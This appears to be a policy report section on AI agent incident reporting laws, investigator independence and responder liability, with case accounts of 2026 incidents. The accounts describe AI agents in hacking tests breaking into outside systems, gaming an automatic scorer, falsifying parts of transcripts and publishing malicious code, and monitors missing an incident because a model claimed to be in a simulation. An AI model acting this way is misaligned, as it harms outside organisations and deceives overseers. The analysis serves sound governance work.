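| What the agent did | Whom the companies must tell in the US | Whom they must tell in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed Social Security numbers (or similar data), and an outsider opened the file | The warehouse chain, the workers and often the attorney general | The warehouse chain, the data protection authority and, if the risk is high, the workers |
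| Changed bank details, but no outsider saw them | The warehouse chain, if the contract requires it | The warehouse chain and usually the authority |
| Changed the warehouse's stock counts | The warehouse chain, if the contract requires it | The same |
| Changed the payroll company's own sales forecasts | Nobody | Nobody |

PocketOS's deleted database is more like the changed bank details than the exposed file, because its customers lost data but nobody stole any. US breach laws therefore probably required no notice, though the GDPR would have treated the loss of personal data as a breach. After a serious AI agent failure, an American company can have no duty to inform anyone except a customer whose contract requires it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend telling the government about control incidents, but their guidance is voluntary.

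### Why a client might prefer not to know

Reporting duties may give a company a reason to investigate badly. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The duty to report begins when the company knows enough about the incident.
2. A responder's work produces that knowledge.
3. Reporting is costly.
4. The company therefore gains if the responder works slowly or looks at less.

Most reporting deadlines start when the company knows about the incident, but how much it must know varies. The SEC's rule favours delay most, since the four days begin only when the company decides that the incident is material. Some state laws also allow extra time for an investigation. California introduced a 30-day limit in January 2026, but a business may take longer if it needs to determine the scope of the breach or restore its systems.

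A "reasonable belief" trigger leaves less room for delay. If a monitor shows on Monday that the payroll agent copied Social Security numbers, a 72-hour rule based on reasonable belief would probably put the deadline on Thursday, even if the responder takes ten days to confirm who opened the file. US health privacy rules are stricter still. They treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known of it through reasonable diligence. They also attribute to the organisation what its staff and agents know, so a hospital cannot postpone its deadline by asking a responder to keep quiet.

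These rules work better against slow inquiries than against narrow ones. The payroll company could hire a responder to stop the agent and restore the bank details, but leave the shared folder out of the contract. The work might take two days and look exemplary, yet nobody would learn about the Social Security numbers. A regulator would have to discover them another way before it could ask whether the company had been diligent. The responder would have little reason to object, especially if it were paid a fixed fee.

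Companies often learn of an incident from a customer, an employee or the affected party, and the responder then determines its scope. A thorough investigation can remove a duty to report, because many states excuse notice when the investigation finds that harm is unlikely. A company with a mild incident therefore gains from investigating carefully. The incentive to avoid investigating is strongest when the company suspects that the findings will be bad.

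The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that class actions sometimes follow public reports of incidents affecting more than 3,000 people, and advises against reporting where no law requires it. But the risk of a lawsuit also depends partly on what the company does next. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) found that the odds of a federal lawsuit over a breach were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and about six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. Staying silent while thieves use the data could therefore make a lawsuit more likely.

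Concealment also carries penalties. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company *D*. If the company hides the incident, it comes out anyway with probability *q*, and the company then pays *D* plus a penalty *K*. Hiding costs less on average only if *q*(*D* + *K*) < *D*, or *q* < *D*/(*D* + *K*). If reporting costs $1 million and the penalty is $4 million, hiding saves money on average when the chance of exposure is below 20%. With a $1 million penalty, the threshold rises to 50%.

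In 2018, Yahoo's successor company paid the SEC $35 million for failing to tell investors about a huge breach for almost two years. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and of concealing a crime. While the FTC was investigating an earlier breach at Uber, he arranged to pay hackers $100,000 and have them sign non-disclosure agreements. He received three years' probation. A personal conviction may deter executives more than a corporate fine, but prosecutions of this kind are rare.

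AI incidents can be especially hard for outsiders to detect. Greenberg Traurig notes that stolen data often turns up for sale, but a control incident may leave clear evidence only in the operator's transcripts. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, describe a model under test that submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered this and other incidents in late September and told the department on October 8. A reporting clock that ran from discovery would have started about four months after the first application. If Anthropic had never searched its transcripts, the clock might never have started.

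Reporting rules whose deadlines start when a company learns of an incident can penalise companies that search for incidents. A duty to monitor would help more than a shorter deadline, because companies could not then avoid triggering the deadline by choosing not to look.

Some delay can be justified. A company that reports early could mistake an agent's own error for an attack and send other companies looking for an intruder who does not exist. Greenberg Traurig lists premature statements that an incident is contained, or that it affected no data, among the most damaging mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum also warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis.

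This argument is good grounds for not demanding complete reports within 72 hours, but it does little to justify delaying the first notice. NIS2 requires a warning, then a fuller notice, then a final report, and Article 73 lets a provider submit an incomplete report first. The payroll company could tell its customer on Monday that the agent had copied worker data, that the company had closed the folder, and that it did not yet know who had opened it, and the responder's later findings would not contradict any of this.

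### What breach laws have achieved

California's breach law took effect in 2003 and other states followed at different times, which gave economists a way to measure the effect. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used complaints that consumers made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009. In simplified form, they estimated:

theft<sub>*st*</sub> = state effect<sub>*s*</sub> + period effect<sub>*t*</sub> + *β* × law<sub>*st*</sub> + other factors

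Here *s* is a state, *t* is a period, and "law" is 1 once the state has a breach law and 0 before. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as consistently more fraud in one of them. The period effect removes national trends. *β* then compares the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not.

They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average, which is useful but modest. An earlier version of the study, with data up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. FTC complaints are also an imperfect measure, since a notice may prompt complaints from victims who would otherwise have stayed silent. This would make the laws look less effective than they were.

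Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared the effects of laws with different requirements. He used FTC complaints since 2000 and a synthetic control method, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar trends beforehand. Basic disclosure to consumers had a small effect. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that made companies report even low-risk breaches seemed to increase reports of identity theft by about 4%.

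People who receive a letter about a trivial breach may ignore it and then ignore the next one, while a regulator can compare many reports and punish a company that handles its data badly. This favours reporting a wide range of AI incidents to an authority and a narrower range to the public. But the analogy with data breaches is limited, because a person can freeze their credit file after a data breach but may be unable to do anything after hearing that a model evaded its controls.

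*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7% if the company had disclosed it and about 3.6% if the company had withheld it. The researchers concluded that managers had withheld the more severe attacks, and estimated that managers disclosed only when investors already saw about a 40% chance of an attack. The data predate the SEC's current rule, which makes withholding an attack riskier.

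Companies also seem to time their disclosures strategically. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (2022), Foerderer and Schuetz found that companies tended to announce serious breaches on days when the press was likely to be busy with other news.

The time from discovery to notice is less well studied, and law firms supply much of the data. BakerHostetler, one of the leading firms on insurers' panels, reported in 2019 that its clients took 56 days on average to notify people after discovering an incident. The forensic investigation averaged 28 days, which explains only about half of the wait. Identifying whose data was in the files and finding their addresses takes up some of the remaining time, but the averages don't show how much of that time was avoidable.

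This research shows that companies withhold bad news and choose when to release it, which makes the motive to delay believable. However, it includes no observed case of a client telling a responder to slow down. The interviews with breach lawyers are closer to direct evidence, but they did not measure delay either.

### Article 73 and fast repair

Article 73 also requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

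When a hiring model marks down applicants from a protected group, this counts as a serious incident if it breaks EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider's engineers will want to retrain the model at once. If they overwrite the old weights, an authority can no longer run the biased version to check what caused the bias. Clearing an agent's memory or rewriting its instructions can also destroy evidence.

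As worded, the rule covers investigations that alter a system, not every repair. The two often overlap in practice, because engineers find faults by changing one thing and seeing whether the problem goes away. A cautious provider would therefore inform the authorities before most repairs, though it does not need their approval. An authority has seven days to take appropriate measures after receiving a report, but the article does not make the provider wait for them. Informing the authority might delay a repair by an hour if the authority accepts urgent notices, or by a whole weekend if the provider's lawyers want to perfect the wording first.

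The provider can avoid most of the conflict by copying the weights, instructions, settings and stored memory, then repairing one version and keeping the other for the authorities. With a hosted model, the provider would again depend on the model's developer to keep the exact version. Companies that use software to roll back faulty systems automatically should have the software save a copy first, because the rollback will happen before anyone can inform an authority.

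Containment usually raises no problem under Article 73, because revoking keys, isolating a machine or suspending the service does not alter the system. A provider therefore could not sensibly use the article as a reason to keep a harmful model running. Restoring service quickly is more of a problem, because the provider loses income while the service is down and so has an incentive to restore it before the evidence is preserved.

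The restriction applies to the provider, but a deployer may hire an outside responder who doesn't know about it and clears the agent's memory on the first night. A one-line clause in the retainer could address this by requiring the responder to make a copy before changing the system. Companies have until at least December 2027 to add the clause, but the copy would be just as useful to their own investigators now.

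### Federal demands for incident records

On October 9, 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's report about the visa forms and other incidents. It announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this duty "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the duty or what the penalties would be. It also did not define an incident or set a deadline beyond "immediately". A week later, the official US guidance still treated such reports as voluntary.

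Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the task force has since put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could create a reporting regime instead. A statute could set the trigger, deadline and penalty that the October statement lacked.

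The FTC instead asked for records. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

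The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which does not depend on a notification deadline. It can ask about near misses that no reporting law covers, and for documents from before anyone at the company recognised an incident, such as alerts that staff dismissed. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency will compare the companies' safety claims to customers with their own records. Under that theory, a company can face FTC action for hiding an incident that it had no specific duty to report.

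The demands could also reach responders. Curi reports that the agency plans to send more of them to "third party AI organizations", but doesn't name any. Firms that tested the models or investigated the incidents would hold some of the most useful records, and legal privilege would probably protect only some of those records. The prospect of a subpoena gives responders another reason to write less, and clients another reason to hire them only through lawyers.

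The investigation makes concealment more dangerous for the two companies, as an investigation did for Sullivan at Uber. Its effect on other companies is less clear. They have seen Anthropic search its own transcripts, publish what it found, and then receive a public rebuke and a subpoena. Some may report early, before an investigator finds the incident, while others may search less. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the task force that wants companies to come forward, so a company that reports to the task force may reasonably worry about the FTC.

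The administration seems to recognise this problem. A memo dated December 7 gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber incidents and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported. The memo concerns cyber threats, so it may not protect a company whose agent made unauthorised payments without breaking into anything. A memo to federal agencies also cannot stop lawsuits by states or private parties. On the day the FTC sent its first demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about its chatbot's safety.

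## Who appoints the investigator and who answers for the result

Most of what the public knows about the AI agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 comes from the developers testing them. The FTC can compel two of those developers to hand over records, but the agency may never publish those records. For now, readers of a company's account of its own incident have to ask how free the investigators were to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

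### Four tests of independence

An investigator's independence depends on who appoints it, who pays it, who controls its access to evidence and who decides what it may publish. A company that appoints the investigator can choose a lenient one or set a scope that excludes embarrassing questions. A company that pays the investigator can withhold future work. If the company controls the evidence, it can choose which transcripts the investigator sees, and if it controls publication, it can suppress even a thorough and honest report.

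| Investigator | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | Who controls the evidence? | Who decides what to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| A firm hired by the developer | The developer or its lawyer | The developer or its insurer | The developer | Usually the developer |
| A firm hired by the affected party | The affected party or its lawyer | The affected party or its insurer | The affected party for its own systems; the developer for the rest | Usually the affected party |
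| An insurer's panel firm | The policyholder or its lawyer, from the insurer's list | Mostly the insurer | The policyholder and its suppliers | The policyholder and its lawyer |
| A public investigator | The state | Taxpayers | The investigator, if it can compel evidence | The investigator, within legal limits |

The tests describe incentives, not honesty. A developer's own staff fail all four, yet they are normally the fastest responders because they already have the logs. Speed matters more than independence while an agent is still doing damage. Independence becomes important later, when somebody has to decide what caused the incident, whether the system is safe to restart and who should pay.

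Independence is also of limited use without access. Hugging Face's forensic specialists were independent of OpenAI but had no access to its transcripts or model. The FTC can demand the records, but its job is to find unlawful business practices, so it has little reason to explain why an agent misbehaved.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The Decoder reports that the company had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI made the connection.

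OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies linked the break-in at Hugging Face to activity in OpenAI's research systems. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating the break-in. The link became clear only when the companies compared their evidence. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on July 21, eight days after the intrusion ended.

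OpenAI then investigated itself, with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers, which may help keep the findings privileged. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked, published its report first. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that this report was 23 pages long and that OpenAI had contributed to it.

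METR and Redwood Research provided the outside check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms. OpenAI invited the investigators and set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13. It paid no fee, because METR does not accept payment for such work, but it gave METR free use of its models, and METR used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also provided the transcripts and could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR could describe the terms and say whether important information was missing. The review therefore did well on payment, poorly on appointment and access, and only partly well on publication.

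Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. They ended up with about 1,300. If all three had spent ten hours a day reading, they would have had about eight minutes for each transcript, and the transcripts were extremely long. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

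The review still added substantially to OpenAI's account. OpenAI first said that its models broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the automatic scorer so that they could fool it. This affects the fix, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Even an investigator with full access therefore needs to compare transcripts with records that the agents could not alter.

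The review covered much less of OpenAI's own conduct. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had asked how OpenAI detected the breach, whether similar incidents had preceded it and how quickly the company warned those affected. According to OpenAI's later technical report, its responders discovered on July 5, after the second of two alerts, that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut it down. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But METR did not review OpenAI's investigation process or planned repairs. It also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the public relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of how its staff handled the warnings.

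An investigator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for its next invitation. METR says it needs good working relationships with developers and knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It says this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

Lawmakers rely on this kind of access too. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the case to a U.S. Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He could draw on what METR's investigators had seen at OpenAI, but they had seen it only because OpenAI gave them access.

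### The incidents Anthropic found

Anthropic found its incidents by looking for them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that Anthropic began on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and by the next had identified three break-ins, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The best argument for self-investigation is that an investigation that relied on victims to complain might never have started.

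The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while preparing evidence for METR, so the public learned of it about eight months late. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. This search was much wider than the original one, but it relied on Claude to check the records of other Claude models. That is risky because, in Anthropic's own tests, some of its new monitors would have missed the most worrying incident. The model's written reasoning led them to conclude that it was in a simulation.

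Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment problem, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made its models look worse, but the milder explanation stood for more than a month, and outsiders without the transcripts could do little to test it.

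Irregular, the company that built the test environments, helped with the review and began its own investigation. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic had noticed that the tests were connected to the internet, so each had an interest in how the other described the mistake. Anthropic said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to get repairs done, but it leaves open who was at fault.

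METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than METR's terms at OpenAI. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. METR's list of posts up to November 5 includes no report on these incidents, but it also omits the August report on OpenAI, so the absence may be only weak evidence that no report was published.

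Outsiders can occasionally check part of an account without permission. *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), describes how a researcher called Boyd identified the malicious software package that one of Anthropic's models had published. Boyd could do this because the package had appeared in a public code library. A break-in at a private company usually leaves no public trace.

A public body can also end up investigating its own test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident on August 4 in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, to which the institute had deliberately connected it. The institute is independent of Anthropic, but it had designed the test that went wrong. Its independence was still useful. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos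 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

| Incident | Who detected it? | Who investigated? | How long until the public knew? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the link later | Both companies and their advisers | 3 days after it ended; 8 days for OpenAI's role | METR and Redwood, on the models' behaviour |
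| Anthropic's first three | Anthropic | Anthropic and Irregular | Over 3 months for the earliest | METR, under an agreement signed later |
| Anthropic's fourth | Anthropic | Anthropic | About 8 months | METR, under the same agreement |
| The UK institute's test | The institute reported it | The institute, with a separate review by Anthropic | Public by August 4 | Each can check the other |

Google and Meta also disclosed test escapes that summer, but the two cases add little to what is known about independent investigation. A company's confirmation that a break-in happened does not establish who detected it, how long the company knew, or whether an outsider has seen the evidence.

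### Who may cut the report

Developers have kept considerable control over publication, even when they give outsiders good access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under terms that allowed Anthropic to redact or veto it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but even an unused veto can influence a draft.

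METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had different terms two weeks later. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say when it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

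Neither review concerned an incident, but the terms would matter just as much in an incident investigation. METR's readers at least know that important evidence is missing, whereas readers might never learn that a vetoed report existed. Before starting work, an investigator should therefore insist on the right to announce redactions. This right has limits, since METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

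### An experiment on who pays

The strongest evidence on the effect of who pays comes from factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a treatment group. For these factories, the researchers picked the auditor at random instead of letting the factory choose. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Other technicians returned to some factories without warning to repeat the readings. In the second year, auditors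 earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors wrote down whatever number would pass. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly in the treatment group, so the difference did not come simply from choosing better auditors.

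Factories in the treatment group also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator could punish serious violations.

The experiment suggests that how auditors are appointed and paid affects what they report, even when the auditors are the same people. The treatment combined random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. A developer that only paid its investigator through a neutral fund should not expect an 80% improvement.

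Cheating is also harder to prove in AI investigations than in factory audits. A second technician can put another probe in the same chimney, but there may be no comparable way to measure why an agent misbehaved. Cotra (2026), who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Random assignment would also achieve little if only two or three organisations could do the work and all of them wanted to stay on good terms with the developers.

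Repeated tests are the easiest part of an investigation for a second team to reproduce. Suppose a responder reports that a repaired agent failed in none of 300 test runs. A second team, which the client did not choose, could rerun the same tests on a preserved copy of the agent and compare the results. It could also check a sample of the transcripts that the first team classed as harmless. Neither check would establish what caused the incident, but a responder that expected them would have less reason to cut corners.

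### Investigators under somebody else's rules

When criminals steal card numbers from a shop, the payment card networks can require the shop to hire a PCI Forensic Investigator. The shop chooses and pays the firm, but it must choose from a list approved by the industry's standards council, and it cannot pick a firm that has recently assessed its card security. The shop does not control the final report, which also goes to the card networks and the shop's bank.

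This arrangement limits the client's influence over appointment and reporting, though the client still pays. It works because a shop that refuses to cooperate could lose the ability to take card payments. But it is not neutral, because the card networks wrote the rules and can use the findings to charge the shop's bank for fraud losses, which the bank then passes on to the shop. The report is not normally public. A shop that expects a dispute may also have its lawyer commission a separate, confidential investigation, as Target did.

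An AI developer could apply a similar rule to customers that run high-risk agents, requiring them to use an approved investigator after a serious incident and cutting off access to the model if they refused. But the developer would then write the rules for investigations that might find its own model at fault. No organization has the power over the developer that a card network has over merchants. The developer's insurer or largest customers might have it if they were willing to withdraw cover or business, but for the largest developers only a government is likely to have enough leverage.

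Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the government of the country where an air accident happens normally leads the investigation. Countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, or where its operator is based, can send representatives. The purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads air accident investigations, with public money and the power to demand evidence. Under its "party system", the airline and the manufacturer provide much of the technical expertise by lending engineers, who help collect facts under the board's direction. The companies may not send lawyers or insurers. The board's own staff write the analysis, and the board decides the probable cause and publishes it. US law bars the use of the board's report in lawsuits for damages, although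 plaintiffs can use the underlying factual records. Companies therefore get some legal protection even though the findings are public, a combination that breach attorneys rarely achieve.

The party system creates a conflict of interest that would carry over to AI. The manufacturer's engineers may know the aircraft better than anyone at the board, but their employer may face large claims. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study for the board, warned about this conflict and recommended that the board draw more on outside experts. An AI investigator would depend even more on the developer, because the developer may be the only organisation able to run the model.

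Air accident investigations are also slow. Annex 13 sets a target of one year for the final report, and difficult cases take longer. That delay is acceptable when the wreckage is in a guarded hangar, but an AI developer may replace its model several times in a year. A public AI investigator would need to secure the weights and logs in the first days, publish early findings, and leave containment to the company and its responder.

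### Cost, expertise and trade secrets

The first objection to independent investigation is that it costs too much. METR's six days of work at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing, not counting salaries, and covered only part of the incident. A small shop could not pay that much to investigate 400 mistaken refunds, and should not have to. Just as aviation authorities do not send a full team to every hard landing, a sensible system would reserve independent investigations for incidents that seriously harm outsiders or show that an agent has escaped its developer's control. A levy on developers could fund them. METR has raised commitments of around $71 million, partly to investigate incidents, but a programme that relies on donors can choose its cases and may run out of money.

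Qualified investigators are scarcer than money to pay them. Many of the people who can investigate a frontier model have worked at a developer or tested its models, or hope to do so again. Strict rules on conflicts of interest could exclude nearly all of them. Looser rules with full disclosure would be more practical for now. For example, METR could examine a model it had tested before release, while someone else judged whether that test should have caught the problem.

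Developers' concern about trade secrets is partly justified. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty direct extracts from its models' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than a hundred. Publishing them all might have shown competitors how the models worked. An investigator that holds such material also becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

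These concerns are a good reason to restrict publication, but a weaker reason to restrict access. An investigator can see everything, publish only part of it and say what was left out, and a regulator can receive the full version. Secrecy also matters less for some of the most important facts, such as the date of an alert, the name of the person who dismissed it and the reason for restarting a test, because they reveal very little about how to train a model.

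### When the responder gets it wrong

Affinity Gaming, a US casino operator, hired the security firm Trustwave in 2013 after criminals stole its customers' card details. According to Affinity's complaint, Trustwave reported that it had contained the breach, but another firm's security test later found suspicious activity. Affinity then hired Mandiant, which concluded that the intruders had still been active during and after Trustwave's investigation. Affinity sued Trustwave in a Nevada federal court in December 2015, alleging that the firm had examined only a small part of Affinity's systems and misrepresented the result.

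Trustwave disputed the claims, and no reported trial verdict decided whether its work was inadequate. The case therefore shows that a dissatisfied client may sue a responder, but not how much care a court would require. Some of the evidence against Trustwave came from a competitor. This is common in such disputes because a client usually learns that an investigation was poor from the next firm it hires.

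Contracts usually make such claims worth much less than the client's loss. A liability cap limits what the responder must pay, often to the fees for the job or a small multiple of them. Other clauses exclude lost profits or disclaim any promise that the work will succeed. An indemnity obliges one side to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other. NCC Group's standard contract requires its clients to cover such claims against NCC Group.

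A low liability cap can also make the responder less careful. Suppose the shop pays its responder $120,000, and the contract caps the responder's liability at that amount. Another $30,000 of searching would cut the chance of a second, $2 million incident from 20% to 10%, saving an expected $200,000. But a responder that had to pay for the search would reduce its own expected liability by only $12,000 (0.1 × $120,000), even if the shop could always prove fault. The cap would have to exceed $300,000 before liability alone made the search worthwhile for the responder.

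Unlimited liability would cause different problems. Few firms could insure themselves against a client's worst possible loss, and those that stayed in business might refuse AI work or delay every risky decision. A contract can instead protect a responder that shuts down an agent in good faith and turns out to be wrong, while setting a much higher liability cap for one that claims to have searched systems it never examined.

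A responder who concludes that "the agent is fixed" risks a lawsuit if the fault returns. Reporting that "the agent failed in none of 300 runs, which makes a failure rate above 1% unlikely" is more useful to the client and easier to defend. If the fault then appears once in a thousand conversations, that is consistent with the report, and the responder has not necessarily done anything wrong.

An affected party has a weaker claim against the responder than the client does, because it did not sign the contract and US courts often refuse to let outsiders recover purely financial losses caused by careless work. If a developer's responder wrongly declared an agent contained and the agent got into a hospital's systems again, the hospital would probably do better to sue the developer. Even if the hospital sued the responder successfully, an indemnity might require the developer to cover the damages.

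Hiring a responder does not normally transfer the client's legal duties. CIRCIA, the US reporting law for critical sectors, will let an incident response company, an insurer or a law firm file a report for a client, but the client remains responsible for complying. The GDPR likewise requires the company that decides how to use personal data to notify the data protection authority, even when a supplier's system caused the breach.

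Regulators take a similar view of other outsourced work. In 2022 a Morgan Stanley business paid the SEC $35 million over its disposal of old hard drives. It had hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data, and some of the drives ended up in an online auction with customers' information still on them. The bank was still responsible despite the moving company's failings, because it had chosen the company and failed to supervise it.

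A company that hires a competent responder and gives it full access can more easily show that it took reasonable care, which may reduce a penalty. But suppose the payroll company's responder wrongly reports that no outsider opened the folder of Social Security numbers. The payroll company then doesn't warn the warehouse chain, so the chain doesn't warn its workers, and the regulator pursues those two companies first. The payroll company can then try to recover its losses from the responder, up to the cap in the contract.

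## How lessons reach other organisations

A company that has paid for an investigation gains little by telling other companies what it found. Suppose the online shop's responder traces the 400 refunds to the way one model version reads returns policies. Publishing an account that other shops could use might cost $5,000 in staff and legal time, plus an expected $20,000 in lawsuits and lost customers. If 1,000 other shops run similar agents and each would save $200 on average, the account would save them $200,000 in total. The shop would bear all of the cost and receive none of the benefit, so it has good reason not to publish. This imbalance is typical, although the figures here are invented.

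In December 2025, 36 experts at a closed meeting in London listed much the same risks: damage to reputation, legal liability and attention from regulators. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of the meeting by the non-profit The Future Society, adds that companies required to report may write poor reports just to comply, while those that report voluntarily tend to leave out the most serious harms. Competitors also worry that exchanging information will break antitrust law.

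### What other organisations need to know

The shop's experience could produce three kinds of knowledge, which different people need at different times.

| Knowledge | Who uses it | How long it stays useful | What it must contain | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Staff who run similar systems | Hours or days | Signs of trouble and something to do at once | The cause, the victim and the loss |
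| Causes | Engineers at developers and deployers | Until the model or software changes | Model version, tools, triggering conditions and test results | The victim and the loss |
| Frequencies | Insurers and regulators | Years | Counts of incidents, sizes of losses and the number of systems in use | Most technical detail |

On Monday morning, the shop could warn other organisations that agents on this model version may be making unjustified refunds, and advise them to have a person approve each one. It would not need to know the cause to do this. Explaining the cause has to wait for the reruns, and is riskier for the shop because the explanation may show that somebody gave the agent too much freedom.

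Companies that exchange security information mostly exchange warnings, such as lists of suspicious network addresses. INSA, a US association for the intelligence and security professions, observed in 2024 that firms generally withhold their financial losses and anything that could identify them, and saw no need for them to share these details. Withholding them is reasonable if the aim is to block an attacker, but insurers cannot price AI cover from warnings alone.

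### Existing channels

A responder's report goes to the client or its lawyer, if the lawyer allows a written report at all. The responder's staff can use what they learned at the next client. Some firms also publish annual surveys that anyone can read, such as Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* and Mandiant's *M-Trends*. These surveys show how intruders usually get in, but they can appear a year after the events and cover only the cases that reached the firm and its partners. If AI agents caused 10% of a firm's cases, the reason could be that agents often fail or that the firm advertises for AI work.

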